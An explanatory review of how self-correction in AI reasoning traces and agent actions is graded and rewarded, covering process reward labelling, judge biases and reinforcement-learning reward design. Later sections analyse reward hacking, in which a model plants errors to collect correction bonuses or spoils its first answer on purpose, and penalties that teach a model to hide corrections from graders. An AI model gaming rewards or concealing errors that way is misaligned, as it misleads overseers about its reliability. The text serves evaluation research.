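### When the mistake is an action

Retracting an error works when the error has not yet affected anything outside the trace. But an AI agent, which uses tools and software to carry out tasks, can act on an error before retracting it. If an agent deletes the wrong file and then writes "Wait, that was the wrong file", the correction is accurate, but the file is still gone.

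*When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset that handles repaired mistakes well. It contains 1,403 errors from 1,259 agent traces, on tasks such as browsing websites and editing spreadsheets. For each error, it records the steps at which the error began, the agent recognised it, and the agent recovered, wherever these could be observed. An apology alone doesn't count as recovery, which requires evidence about the state of the task, such as a screenshot or a confirmation that an action succeeded.

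In one trace, an agent looking up flights selects the browser's address bar at step 3 instead of the departure airport field, and types "SEA" there at step 4. It recognises the problem at step 5, but doesn't reopen the airline's page and resume the search until step 8. A grader looking only for retractions would mark the error as repaired three steps too early.

Agents recovered from 725 of the 1,403 errors without help. In 172 of these cases they never visibly recognised the error. Recovery and retraction can each happen without the other. The median recovery took two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks, but the slowest took 78. Such a delay matters if other people or programs can act on the mistake in the meantime.

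Only complete recovery was associated with more success on the whole task. Among the 727 traces with at least one error, agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they recovered from every error, 18.0% when they recovered from some and 20.6% when they recovered from none. This comparison may understate the value of partial repair, because a trace must have at least two errors to recover from only some of them, whereas many of the traces with no recovery may have had just one. Easier tasks may also produce both more recoveries and more successes.

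Duan and colleagues also provide some evidence on whether a repaired mistake predicts later problems. They looked at errors that followed one the agent had already recovered from. Agents recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type and 47.5% of those of a different type. The researchers suggest that agents learn from the first recovery, but it is equally plausible that some types of error are easy to fix every time. The dataset has 200 same-type pairs, so an agent may well repeat a mistake it has repaired, and will usually repair it again.

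In the version of the pen-price example where the model emails the customer a quotation for $25.20 after step 3, the model only recognizes its error at step 4. It doesn't recover until the customer receives a corrected quotation, and even that may not be enough if the customer has already paid or passed the price on. In that case, the grade should reflect the harm done before the correction, even though the final answer of $21.60 is correct.

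Developers who want to know why an agent failed need a different record. *From Anomalies to Failures* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts something as an error only if a chain of causes links it to the task's failure. It lists other irregularities, such as repeated tool calls, as anomalies and doesn't blame the failure on them. It also rates each error by whether fixing it alone would have prevented the failure or made it much less serious. A mistake that the agent fully repaired would normally have no causal link to the failure, so the diagnosis would leave it out.

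Ignoring repaired mistakes makes sense for debugging, because it directs effort to the errors that caused failures. It is poorly suited to safety, because an agent that deletes a customer database and restores it from a backup has caused no failure, but its operator would still want to know about the deletion.

### Matching the score to the purpose

Different users need separate judgments about a repaired mistake, and a single deduction would combine them. The table gives a score for each purpose and shows how it applies to the pen-price trace.

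| Purpose | Suitable score | Effect of the repaired mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Certifying that every line is true | Minimum over all steps, or the position of the first error | The trace fails |
| Checking the argument for the answer | Minimum over the steps that still stand | None (the score is 0.90) |
| Choosing between candidate answers | Last-step score, or a vote weighted by it | Little or none |
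| Estimating a solver's reliability | Mistakes made and mistakes repaired, counted over many problems | One mistake and one repair |
| Charging for time and computing | Length, or credit only for new progress | Two wasted steps |
| Judging actions | The final state, and any harm done before recovery | Depends on what the model did with the $25.20 |

Checking the amended argument works only if the grader correctly identifies which steps the model has withdrawn and gives a low score to any later step that still relies on them. The failed-step fraction could help break ties between candidates, but it shouldn't outweigh evidence about the answer itself.

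Measuring reliability requires counting both the mistakes a model makes and the mistakes it leaves unrepaired, because models with similar final scores can differ greatly in how often they make mistakes. Suppose one model makes 20 mistakes in 100 problems and repairs 18 of them, and another makes three and repairs none. If every unrepaired mistake leads to a wrong answer, the first model gets 98 problems right and the second gets 97, so the first is slightly better for ordinary use. But if someone shortens its traces to save money and it can no longer check its work, it could get as many as 20 wrong, while the second model would do about as well as before.

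## Automatic graders and what self-correction does to them

Paying people to label steps is expensive. DeltaBench's labels cost about $15 per trace, so labeling 100,000 traces at that rate would cost $1.5 million. Developers of process reward models therefore often produce labels automatically, either by continuing the solution from each step to see what answer it reaches or by asking a judge model. The final answer strongly influences both methods, so either can approve a false step if the trace later corrects it and ends with the right answer.

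### Monte Carlo labelling

*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) defines the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the right answer. To estimate it, a model called the completer finishes the solution from that step several times, and a program checks each final answer against the known one. The idea comes from Monte Carlo tree search, which game-playing programs use to judge a position by playing on from it many times.

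Let *K* be the number of continuations, and let *r*(*k*) be 1 if continuation *k* reaches the right answer and 0 if it doesn't. There are two ways to turn the results into a label:

- The soft label is the share of successes, (*r*(1) + … + *r*(*K*)) / *K*.
- The hard label is max{*r*(1), …, *r*(*K*)}, which is 1 if any continuation succeeds and 0 if none does.

Suppose a developer labels step 2 of the pen-price example by sampling eight continuations from steps 1 and 2, including the false total. Six continuations reach the correct answer, $21.60. Five of these retract the 28, and one silently uses 24 instead. The other two keep the 28 and answer $25.20. The soft label is 6/8, or 0.75, and the hard label is 1, so the training data will contain "6 × 4 = 28" as a correct step.

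The 0.75 is a good estimate of how likely this completer is to finish correctly from step 2. Rerunning a trace from the end of step 3 to check whether a repair was luck, as suggested earlier, uses the same procedure. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) distinguish a value model, which predicts future success, from a process reward model, which should judge whether the current step is correct. Problems arise when developers train a process reward model on labels that estimate future success.

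Hard labels get worse as the number of continuations grows, because a false step passes if even one continuation recovers from it. If a completer recovers from a certain false step with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *K* continuations recovers is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. With *p* = 0.2, that is 59% for four continuations, 83% for eight and 97% for 16. *Math-Shepherd* (2023) checked hard labels against 160 steps labelled by hand and found them 86% accurate with four continuations but less accurate with more, apparently because more false steps passed. Reasoning models correct themselves much more often, so they should make this worse.

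The soft label doesn't drift upwards in this way, but it mixes up whether a step is true with how easily the completer can reach the right answer from it. A false step that is easy to repair can score 0.75, while a true step in a problem that the completer finds hard might score 0.25, so no cut-off classifies both correctly. When Zhang and colleagues required more than one success in eight to count a step as correct, their models got steadily worse as they raised the requirement. They recommend accepting a step if any continuation succeeds, but this rule is the most likely to accept a false step that the completer repairs.

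### Errors that appear too late

*SCAN* measured these mistakes by running four completers on the solutions in ProcessBench, where human labels mark the first error. A completer that struggles with a problem can fail even from a correct step, which puts the estimated first error too early. A completer that is good at the problem can repair the error, so the estimate comes too late, at the point where later steps have made the error too hard to repair.

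The unrepaired four-step version of the pen-price trace, which answers $25.20, shows how this happens. The completer can easily recover from the end of step 2, and perhaps once in eight attempts from the end of step 3, but it can't recover after step 4 because the trace has ended. The hard labels are therefore 1, 1, 1, 0, and the first error appears to be at step 4 instead of step 2.

The stronger Qwen completers placed errors too late mostly on questions they usually solved. On these questions, the predicted position was often close to the true one but more likely to be late than early. *SCAN* therefore softens the labels just before the predicted error. Within two steps of it, the label becomes the share of successful continuations divided by the completer's success rate on the whole question, capped at 1. With this change and some data filtering, the ProcessBench score rose from 19.9 to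 59.1.

This helps with errors that a model never repairs, but not with repaired ones. Every step in the original pen-price trace would probably have a hard label of 1, so there would be no predicted error to soften. In fact, the method would never sample continuations for that trace. To save computing, it labels every step of a solution with the right answer as correct if the model usually solves the question. This shortcut is reasonable for the small instruction-tuned models that wrote the method's solutions, but on a reasoning model's traces it would label every repaired error as correct.

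### Discounting continuations that retract the step

Xie and colleagues look for the repairs directly by showing a judge the problem, the steps so far and one successful continuation. If the continuation reached the right answer by revising or negating the step being graded, they count it as a failure for that step. They then apply the soft and hard formulas as before. The table shows the effect on step 2 of the pen-price example.

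| Continuations from step 2 | Number | Plain count | After the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retract the 28 and answer $21.60 | 5 | Success | Failure |
| Silently use 24 and answer $21.60 | 1 | Success | Success |
| Keep the 28 and answer $25.20 | 2 | Failure | Failure |
| **Soft label** | | 0.75 | 0.125 |
| **Hard label** | | 1 | 1 |

The soft label falls from 0.75 to 0.125, which is much closer to the truth. The hard label stays at 1 because one silent recovery is enough to keep it there. Xie and colleagues used hard labels with eight continuations in their experiments. If each continuation had a one-in-eight chance of recovering silently, at least one of the eight would do so, and keep the label at 1, about 66% of the time.

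With a hard label, a false step also keeps its label of 1 if the judge misses even one retraction. Suppose there were no silent recoveries and the judge caught 90% of explicit retractions. With five retractions to find, it would miss at least one 41% of the time.

The published prompt is broader than this definition, because the judge must decide whether the step is "actually correct" and approve it only if it is mathematically valid and the continuation didn't need to fix it. A judge that follows the prompt closely could reject the silent continuation too, and both labels would then fall to 0. But such a judge is largely checking the step itself, which it could do for "6 × 4 = 28" without any continuations. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from spotting retractions and how much from having another model check the arithmetic.

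When Xie and colleagues trained process reward models on 128,000 solutions and tested them on ProcessBench, the correction still raised the average F1 from 30.4 with plain hard labels to 44.3. On problems from the MATH dataset, the share of errors that the model located exactly rose from 21.5% to 41.9%, while the share of clean solutions that it passed hardly changed. The model had mostly become better at finding errors, which is the expected result if the correction removed false steps from those labeled correct.

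Further training raised the average to 57.4. After the first round, the model rescored its own training data. Where its score differed from the label by more than a set threshold, the score replaced the label, and training started again. There were three such rounds, with the threshold falling from 0.3 to 0.1. This could correct some labels in silent recoveries. If the model has learned from other examples that "6 × 4 = 28" looks wrong and scores it 0.2, the label of 1 becomes 0.2. Relabeling could also reinforce a mistake that the model makes consistently, although the test results suggest that it fixed more labels than it spoiled.

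In one of the paper's examples, a solution for the prime factors of 10,101 treats 481 as prime, but 481 is 13 × 37. The model trained on plain labels gave that step 88.9 out of 100. The model trained on corrected labels gave it 42.6, and further training lowered the score to 35.8.

Many labels were still wrong after the correction. Xie and colleagues compared them with human labels from PRM800K, and for the completer they used in training, accuracy rose only from 66.5% to 69.3%. ProcessBench also consists mainly of short solutions by models that seldom retract anything. The results show that removing repairs from the continuations gives a better detector of first errors, but not how that detector would score the rest of a trace after a retraction.

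### Continuations compared with judges

Step labels can vary with the model used to complete the solution. Yang and colleagues had two completion models, one built on Qwen2.5 and the other on Llama 3.1, label the steps of the same 1,000 solutions. They agreed on only 79% of the labels, and agreement fell as the solutions got longer. Whether a step is correct doesn't depend on which model continues from it, so at least one label must be wrong in each of the other 21% of cases. Some of the agreement will also be due to chance. If each model approved 80% of steps at random, they would agree 68% of the time.

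Yang and colleagues also compared the two ways of labelling on the same solutions, which had nearly a million steps. Monte Carlo labelling, with eight continuations per step, took about 23,040 hours of A100 GPU time, or roughly 80 seconds per step. They trained one process reward model on these labels and another on labels from a judge that followed their rules on error propagation and cessation. Each model picked the best of 64 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems. The model trained on the judge's labels picked a correct solution for 78.6% of the problems and the other for 76.0%, a difference of 13 problems. When the solutions came from a Llama model instead, the gap was 41 problems.

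This works only if the judge is good. People accepted 96.3% of o1's step labels, but only 72.6% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's and 66.8% of GPT-4o's. Newer models will probably do better, but a developer who replaces Monte Carlo labels with a cheap judge's may be trading one source of error for another.

Zhang and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, compared Monte Carlo, judge and human labels on ProcessBench. The Monte Carlo and judge labels covered the same 860,000 solutions. The human labels came from PRM800K and covered far fewer.

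| Source of labels | F1, easiest problems | F1, hardest problems | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 74.0 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| Judge | 60.9 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| Human | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

Monte Carlo labels did best on primary-school problems and worst on olympiad-level ones. This suggests that repairs weren't the main problem here. If they had been, the labels should have done worst on easy problems, where a completer can most easily repair mistakes. On the hard problems, the completer probably failed to reach the right answer from many correct steps. The balance could be different for traces by reasoning models, since those models solve more problems and repair more errors.

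The ranking reversed when each model had to pick the best of eight solutions and only the final answer counted. The Monte Carlo version averaged 65.9%, the judge version 65.3% and the human version 64.9%. The differences are small, and a simple majority vote beat all three with 66.2%. Still, it makes sense that labels based on final answers would help a model predict final answers. It also explains why Zhang and colleagues found that the last step's score worked best for models trained on Monte Carlo labels, while the product or the minimum worked better for the others. If every score is a forecast of the final result, the last forecast uses the most information, and multiplying forecasts of the same event makes little sense.

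Their own remedy was to keep only the solutions on which both methods agreed about the location of the error. About 40% survived, and a model trained on those did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all the judge's labels. In the pen-price example, where the trace corrects its own error, a good judge would put the first error at step 2 and Monte Carlo labelling would find no error, so the filter would discard the trace. If the judge missed the error, the filter would keep the trace and label every step correct. Either way, the model wouldn't learn from this trace that a false step can precede a right answer.

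Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which accepted 88% of the repaired solutions in the test by Yang and colleagues, was trained with this filter. On ProcessBench solutions that contain a false step but reach the right answer, it found the error in 53.9% of cases, averaged over the four problem sets. That was far more than other open models of its size. MathShepherd-PRM-7B, which accepted only 27% of the repaired solutions, found the error in 13.9% of cases, which makes it even less likely that its rejections came from finding the repaired mistake.

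### Judges that know the right answer

A judge can read each step, so in principle it doesn't need to know the final answer. In practice, researchers often provide the correct answer to make grading easier. Yang and colleagues included it in their prompt, and THINK-Bench gives its judge a full reference solution. Yeadon and colleagues tested how this information affects grading.

Eight judges, ranging from Qwen3-32B to Fable 5, graded the 237 physics traces described earlier. Of these, 130 had a right answer and no error, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 had a right answer but a false step. The judges had to report whether each trace contained an error and, if so, which step held the first one. All of them received the annotation rules, under which a false claim counts as an error even if the trace later corrects it. In one condition, the judges saw only the problem and the trace. In another,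 they also saw the right answer, described as known to be correct, and a warning that a solution can reach it and still contain a false step.

The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of flawed traces a judge flags and the share of clean traces it passes. A judge that flags everything or nothing scores 0.5. The figures below are averages over the eight judges.

| Measure | Without the answer | With the answer |
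|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.637 | 0.796 |
| Flawed traces flagged | 0.619 | 0.836 |
| Clean traces passed | 0.655 | 0.757 |
| First error located exactly | 0.261 | 0.379 |

Judges caught more errors when they knew the answer, but nearly all the improvement came from traces with wrong answers, where the share flagged rose by 0.299. On the 24 traces with a right answer and a false step, the share flagged fell by 0.083. With so few traces, the fall may be due to chance (95% confidence interval −0.196 to +0.030), but there is no sign that the judges improved on them.

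A program that only compared final answers would have beaten the average judge. It would flag 83 of the 107 traces with errors (77.6%) because their answers were wrong, and it would pass all 130 clean traces. Its balanced accuracy would be 0.888, even though it would miss every error in a trace with a right answer. On the traces with right answers, the judges' balanced accuracy was 0.586 without the answer and 0.597 with it.

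### Swapping the answer

The traces with wrong answers might contain more obvious errors than the others. To rule this out, Yeadon and colleagues gave seven of the judges the same traces but changed the answer described as correct.

For 82 traces with wrong answers, the researchers gave the judges the trace's own wrong answer. The share of traces flagged was 0.659 lower than when the judges had the true answer and 0.389 lower than when they had no answer. The matching answer often made judges pass errors they could otherwise locate. In 177 cases, a judge working without an answer had named exactly the right step. The judges passed the trace in only two of those cases when given the true answer, but in 98 when given the false one.

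The researchers then gave the judges 50 clean traces, each with a wrong answer that another model had produced for the same question. Flagging rose by 0.580. In 82.9% of the newly flagged cases, the judge blamed a step in the middle of the reasoning that the reference labels treat as sound, instead of the conclusion.

Better judges were also susceptible to this. In the swapped-answer test, Fable 5 flagged 83.3% of the flawed traces when it was given no answer and 19.2% when it was given the matching wrong answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell from 84.1% to 26.8%.

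It is reasonable to trust an answer described as correct, since a right conclusion is evidence of good reasoning. But of the 99 physics questions the team reviewed closely, 16 had a reference answer that was wrong or made no physical sense. If a model makes the same mistake as the reference, a judge has a strong reason to pass its faulty reasoning.

### What this suggests for repaired traces

A repaired trace such as the pen-price example also matches the right answer. The swapped-answer test suggests that this match could make a judge less likely to flag "6 × 4 = 28", even if it would have found the error without the answer. The later steps may add to the effect by giving the judge a correct calculation that reaches the same answer.

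The study doesn't isolate this effect. The closest match is the eight traces with repaired or exploratory errors, but the results combine the two kinds. Judges flagged 45.3% of these without the answer and 35.9% with it. With eight judges, that is equivalent to 29 and 23 flags out of 64. A six-flag difference on eight traces is too small to support a conclusion, and the judges may have flagged the wrong step.

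The swapped-answer test isn't a close match for repair either. Its flawed traces ended with wrong answers, and a false claim described as certain hid the problem. A repaired trace ends with the right answer, and the model has withdrawn the mistake. A judge might find the error, decide that it no longer matters and pass the trace despite the instructions. A yes-or-no verdict doesn't show whether the judge disagreed with the convention in this way or failed to find the error.

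A more direct test would use pairs of traces, one containing a retracted error and the other the same trace with the false step and its retraction removed. The judges would label every step of both, with and without the answer. In the pen-price example, a judge would show the effect if it marked step 2 as false only when it didn't know the answer is $21.60.

Until someone runs such a test, it is safer to ask for a verdict before revealing the answer. Yeadon and colleagues did this, then showed judges the right answer and let them revise their verdicts. This gave the best result for locating errors exactly, at 0.418. But on the 24 traces, judges withdrew more correct flags after seeing the answer than when they were only asked to reconsider. It therefore makes sense to keep both verdicts and have a person check traces where a judge withdrew a flag because the answer was right.

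### Judging one step at a time

Hiding the ending is another way to stop it from influencing the judge. Yeadon and colleagues also showed the judges each trace one step at a time, without the later steps or the right answer, and asked whether the current step introduced the first error. At step 2 of the pen-price example, a judge would see only "6 × 4 = 28" and the step before it, so a later correction couldn't lead it to excuse the error.

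Overall, the judges did slightly worse this way than when they read the whole trace without the answer. Their balanced accuracy was 0.614 instead of 0.637, and they located the first error exactly in 19.6% of flawed traces instead of 26.1%. The researchers don't report results for repaired traces separately, so hiding the retraction might still have helped with those.

The comparison also changes several things at once. A judge that reads one step at a time has less context and makes many more decisions, and wrongly flagging one step is enough to flag the whole trace. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of correct steps, it will flag about 11% of clean 12-step traces but 68% of clean 112-step traces. DeepSeek V4 Flash, one of the weaker judges, flagged about 82% of the clean traces in this condition. On long traces, step-by-step verdicts are therefore more useful as labels for individual steps than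 as a single verdict on the whole trace.

Hiding the later steps also causes a problem for all-error grading. A judge that reads only as far as step 3 can tell that the price is based on a false total, but the grader also needs to know whether step 4 retracts the error. One solution is to judge whether each step is true without showing the later ones, then read the whole trace to match errors with retractions.

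### The influence of "wait"

A judge may also respond to the wording of a correction. In *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025) had models choose the better of two answers. The DeepSeek models tended to favour the second. On one set of questions, DeepSeek-R1 picked the human-preferred answer 60% of the time when it came first and 85% of the time when it came second. Inserting "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between the two answers made the models favour the later one even more. The researchers call this superficial reflection bias, and suggest that the models treat the earlier text as preliminary reasoning and the later text as the conclusion.

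Grading steps differs from choosing between two answers, and the tendency to favour the last option was weaker on factual questions. But a retraction also presents two claims in order, with a "wait" between them. A judge that favours the later claim would usually be right about retractions, because most corrections by people and models are presumably improvements. It would be wrong when a model withdraws a correct step, as in the variant of the pen-price example in which step 4 reads, "Wait, 6 × 4 is 28, not 24".

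That variant is an easy way to test any judge. The tester gives the judge the good correction and the bad one, each with and without the word "wait", and leaves out the final answer. A judge that checks the arithmetic should label each correction the same way with or without the word.

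## Rewarding self-correction in training without teaching models to stage it

Developers also use grades as rewards in reinforcement learning. If a visible correction raises the score, a model may learn to catch more of its own mistakes. But it may also learn to stage corrections, either by writing something that looks like a correction but fixes nothing, or by making a mistake on purpose so it can fix it.

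### When planting an error pays

Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and a right answer that follows a visible correction earns an extra *b*. A model that solves the problem directly is right with probability *p*, so its average reward is *p*. If it plants an error and then corrects it, it will occasionally fail to recover, which lowers its chance of success by *c*. Its average reward is then (*p* − *c*)(1 + *b*), and planting pays when

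(*p* − *c*)(1 + *b*) > *p*, or equivalently *b* > *c* / (*p* − *c*).

With *p* = 0.9 and *c* = 0.02, any bonus above about 0.023 makes the average reward higher for planting an error than for solving the problem directly. With a bonus of 0.05, the averages are 0.924 and 0.9.

A model loses the least by planting errors that are easy to repair. If it can reliably multiply 6 by 4, it loses almost nothing by writing 28 and changing it to 24 two lines later. It doesn't need to plan this. If it makes the error by accident and the corrected trace gets a higher reward than its other attempts, training makes both the error and the correction more likely.

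The calculation makes the simplifying assumption that the direct solver never earns the bonus. In practice, it will sometimes make a real mistake and correct it. If it does so and reaches the right answer in a share *s* of its attempts, its average reward is *p* + *sb*, and planting earns more reward than solving directly only if the bonus exceeds *c* / (*p* − *c* − *s*). This threshold is 0.029 with *s* = 0.2 and 0.053 with *s* = 0.5, so in the second case a bonus of 0.05 would be slightly too small to make planting worthwhile. Both values of *s* are plausible, given the rates of self-correction that Nyandwi and colleagues found in thinking models.

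A bonus for every correction is riskier than a single bonus per trace. If a model starts with a 0.9 chance of answering correctly, and each error it plants and retracts lowers that chance by 0.02 but adds 0.05 to the reward of 1 for a right answer, then planting *k* errors earns an average reward of (0.9 − 0.02*k*)(1 + 0.05*k*). This is highest at 12 or 13 planted errors, where it reaches 1.056 but the model gets only about 65% of its answers right.

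Making the bonus very small may not help. Many developers use GRPO, a training algorithm that compares several attempts at the same problem. The usual formula subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation (Abbasloo and Cheng, 2026, *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*). Suppose all eight attempts at a problem are right and two of them contain a correction. If nothing else distinguishes the attempts, those two get about +1.73 and the other six about −0.58, whether the bonus is 0.001 or 1, because the division cancels out its size. This happens on problems that the model always solves, where planting errors is also likely to lose the least reward.

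Developers often make such bonuses conditional on a correct answer. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, recommends this after describing a run that simply added rewards for good behaviour to the reward for correctness. At step 1,302 of that run, the total reward was still rising while accuracy was falling. *R2-Write* (2026), which trains models to revise open-ended writing, also rewards reflection only if the answer earns a positive reward.

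The condition stops a model from collecting the bonus with wrong answers, but it does little to discourage planting. The calculation above includes the condition. Without it, planting would increase the expected reward whenever *b* exceeded *c*, so the threshold would be 0.02 instead of 0.023. *R2-Write* has a more useful safeguard against repeated planting. It averages the scores of all the reflections in a trace, so extra reflections raise the average only if they score above it.

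### When a penalty rewards silence

A developer who penalizes errors can teach a model to hide its corrections instead of staging them, because an explicit retraction makes the error easier to find. A grader will notice the error in a trace that contains "6 × 4 is 24, not 28" more easily than in one that silently switches from 28 to 24.

Suppose a grader gives 1 for a right answer and deducts 0.1 when it finds an error in the reasoning. It finds 95% of the errors that a model openly corrects and 30% of those it silently corrects. The model reaches the right answer 90% of the time when it corrects errors openly and 88% when it does so silently. The average reward is then 0.805 for open correction and 0.85 for silent correction, so training would favour the less accurate method and make errors harder for people to find.

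*RS-Claw-Evolution* (2026), a paper on training AI agents to analyse satellite and aerial images, describes a related problem. An agent that succeeds after many failed attempts may still score below the other successful agents in its group. If the training algorithm applies that low score to every step, it also penalizes the corrections that led to success, and the agent may learn to give up after an error. If the trace scores above average, the algorithm rewards its errors too. The paper warns that the agent could then end up "deliberately outputting erroneous actions".

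Its remedy is to set the credit for those steps to zero. In the pen-price example, if the trace scored above average, step 4 would keep its positive credit but the false total in step 2 would get none. If the trace scored below average, step 4 would not be penalized. This addresses both problems, but only if the developer can tell which steps are errors. Tools often return an error message when an action fails, but a reasoning trace has no such signal when the model writes that 6 × 4 is 28, so it needs a grader, with all the difficulties described in the previous section.

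### Rewarding only the final answer

The simplest way to avoid both problems is to ignore the trace and reward only the final answer. DeepSeek did this with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, except that it also rewarded format. Planting an error then lowers the average reward from *p* to *p* − *c*, and announcing a correction isn't penalized.

Such a reward still weakens the incentive to get the first answer right. *Confident First, Reflective Second* (2026), a paper on models that answer questions about videos, shows why. Let *ρ* be the share of wrong first answers that reflection repairs, and *δ* the share of right first answers that it spoils. A right first answer leads to a right final answer with probability 1 − *δ*, and a wrong one does so with probability *ρ*. Getting the first answer right thus raises the probability of a right final answer by 1 − *ρ* − *δ*. If reflection repairs 60% of wrong answers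 and spoils 5% of right ones, that increase is 0.35, compared with 1 if there were no reflection.

The paper's experiments fit this argument. Training on final answers taught models to recover from mistakes, so reflection went from hurting their accuracy to improving it, but the accuracy of their first answers stayed flat.

This matters if a developer later shortens the traces. It also affects how developers choose between versions of a model. A version with poor first answers has more room to improve, so a developer who chooses the version that gains most from reflection will tend to choose one that answers poorly at first.

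### Rewarding improvement between attempts

Some developers reward improvement directly because ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't always produce self-correction. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) had Google's Gemini models answer a question, read an instruction that the answer might contain an error, and answer again. When they rewarded only the second answer, both answers improved but the gap between them didn't grow. The models learned to make the first answer as good as possible and then not change it.

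Their method, SCoRe, adds a bonus of *α*(*r*₂ − *r*₁) to the reward for the second answer. The rewards for the first and second answers, *r*₁ and *r*₂, are 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and *α* sets the size of the bonus. The table compares three possible rewards. The SCoRe reward in the table is the sum of the rewards for both answers and the bonus, with *α* = 10, the value Abbasloo and Cheng chose when they reimplemented the method.

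| First and second answers | Final answer only | Improvement only | SCoRe total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, then right | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Wrong, then right | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| Right, then wrong | 0 | −1 | −9 |
| Wrong, then wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A model earns a total of 1 + *α* if it gets the first answer wrong and then corrects it, and 2 if it gets both answers right. It therefore earns more by getting the first answer wrong on purpose whenever *α* is greater than 1, which is the range that Kumar and colleagues recommend.

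But the totals matter only if the training algorithm gives the first answer credit for what happens afterwards. According to *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models* (2025), SCoRe computes the reward for each attempt independently. If so, the bonus should mainly change how the model writes its second answer. The paper warns that rewarding only the difference between attempts could lead a model to spoil its first attempt on purpose. Its own method instead adds up the rewards from successive attempts.

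SCoRe also has an initial training stage that rewards only the second answer and penalizes first answers that drift from the original model's. This teaches the model to treat the two attempts differently before the bonus applies.

The published results show no sign of spoiled first answers. On 500 MATH problems, first-answer accuracy rose from 52.6% to 60.0%, and it was also 60.0% in a version trained without the bonus. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, it fell from 53.7% to 52.4%, a difference of only two problems.

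Second answers on the MATH problems improved much more, from 41.4% to 64.4% correct, mainly because the trained model changed far fewer right answers to wrong ones. It did so on 1.4% of problems, compared with 15.8% for the original model. The share of problems on which the model corrected a wrong answer rose only from 4.6% to 5.8%.

Other reward schemes distinguish more kinds of revision. *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine* (2025) compared a flat bonus for any revision with a reward that depended on whether the revision improved the answer. The flat bonus encouraged needless revisions. *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) rewards a revision that fixes a wrong answer, mildly penalizes one that fails to fix it, penalizes revising an answer that was already right, and heavily penalizes a revision that makes a right answer wrong. An answer the model never revises gets no revision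 reward.

These schemes discourage empty double-checking but can still reward a model for planting errors to correct. Under the second scheme, a model that is wrong and then right earns more than one that is right from the start and doesn't revise. The paper first trains the model to reason well without revision, which should help, but the incentive remains in the second stage of training.

### Evidence of planted errors

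There is little published evidence that models plant errors. The most direct report comes from Abbasloo and Cheng at Microsoft Research. They explain that a reward for correcting a flawed first answer gives a model an incentive to degrade that answer, and they say this exploit "has been observed in this codebase". They give no figures or examples, so it isn't clear how often it happened or which version of their reward caused it. Their report also concerns whole first answers, not single false steps inside a trace.

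One training method has the model give an answer, argue against it, judge whether that argument is right, and then give a final answer. The reward includes 1 point for a correct first answer and 0.4 for a correct judgment. A correct final answer usually earns 1 point, but it earns 2 if both the first answer and the opposing answer were wrong.

A model that is right throughout and rules correctly therefore earns 2.4. A model that gets the first answer wrong and recovers earns 1.4 if the opposing argument supplied the right answer and 2.4 if it didn't. Under this version of the reward, a model that plants an error can earn at most as much as one that is right from the start.

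Abbasloo and Cheng also check whether training makes first answers worse. For Qwen3-8B, the average accuracy of first answers was 53.3% before training, 55.6% after training with their method, and 54.1% after training for accuracy alone. For Gemma-2 9B, the figures were 27.0%, 36.9% and 37.0%. If models were planting many errors in their first answers, those answers should have been clearly less accurate than after training for accuracy alone.

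Their version of SCoRe did worse on this check. On Gemma-2 9B, its first answers were right 32.9% of the time, about four percentage points lower than after training for accuracy alone. Between 4.8% and 5.4% of its first attempts during training were in an unusable format, compared with under 2% for the other methods, and giving an unusable answer is an easy way to fail on purpose. But accuracy varied a lot between the three training runs, and SCoRe doesn't reward first answers in the first half of training. These could explain the lower accuracy without the model failing on purpose.

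Discouraging bad corrections also reduced good ones. Abbasloo and Cheng penalize the model for abandoning a right answer and for rejecting a valid challenge. After training, Qwen3-8B kept a right answer against a wrong challenge 88.9% of the time, up from 53.3%. But when its own answer was wrong and the challenger's was right, it ended with the right answer 53.3% of the time, down from 84.1%. Overall accuracy after a challenge still rose from 63.5% to 75.8%.

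### Rewarding the reflection alone

A developer can reward a correction without rewarding the mistake that preceded it. In *Reflect, Retry, Reward*, Bensal, Jamil and colleagues (2025) told a model that it had failed a task, had it write a short reflection on what went wrong, and let it try again. If the second attempt succeeded, the training algorithm rewarded only the words in the reflection, not those in either attempt.

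The failed attempt therefore receives no reward for being wrong. The researchers also collected the failures before training began, to save time, so the model couldn't increase its reward by failing more often. First attempts still improved. On a task of combining numbers to reach a target, Qwen-2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 31.7% to 41.6% on the first attempt and from 38.0% to 50.3% after reflection.

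The method relies on an outside check to detect failure, so it teaches a model to use a warning that its answer was wrong but doesn't teach it to notice an error in the middle of a trace. In the pen-price example, the model would have to submit $25.20, be told that it was wrong, and start again.

Rewarding reflection inside a trace is harder, because a grader has to identify it and judge its quality. *REA-RL* (2025) counts words such as "wait" and "but", and penalizes a response only if these words are rarer than in the bottom fifth of the training data. The penalty is meant to stop a separate reward for brevity from removing reflection altogether. A model gains nothing by using more of these words than it needs to avoid the penalty, but it could avoid the penalty with empty phrases.

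In *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) use a judge that assesses the content of reflections and scores each trace from 0 to 10 on five principles, ranked by importance. The first is truthfulness, which means that a reflection shouldn't invent errors in correct steps or approve incorrect ones. It should also offer a correction, identify exactly where the error is, check the work properly, and make progress instead of repeating itself.

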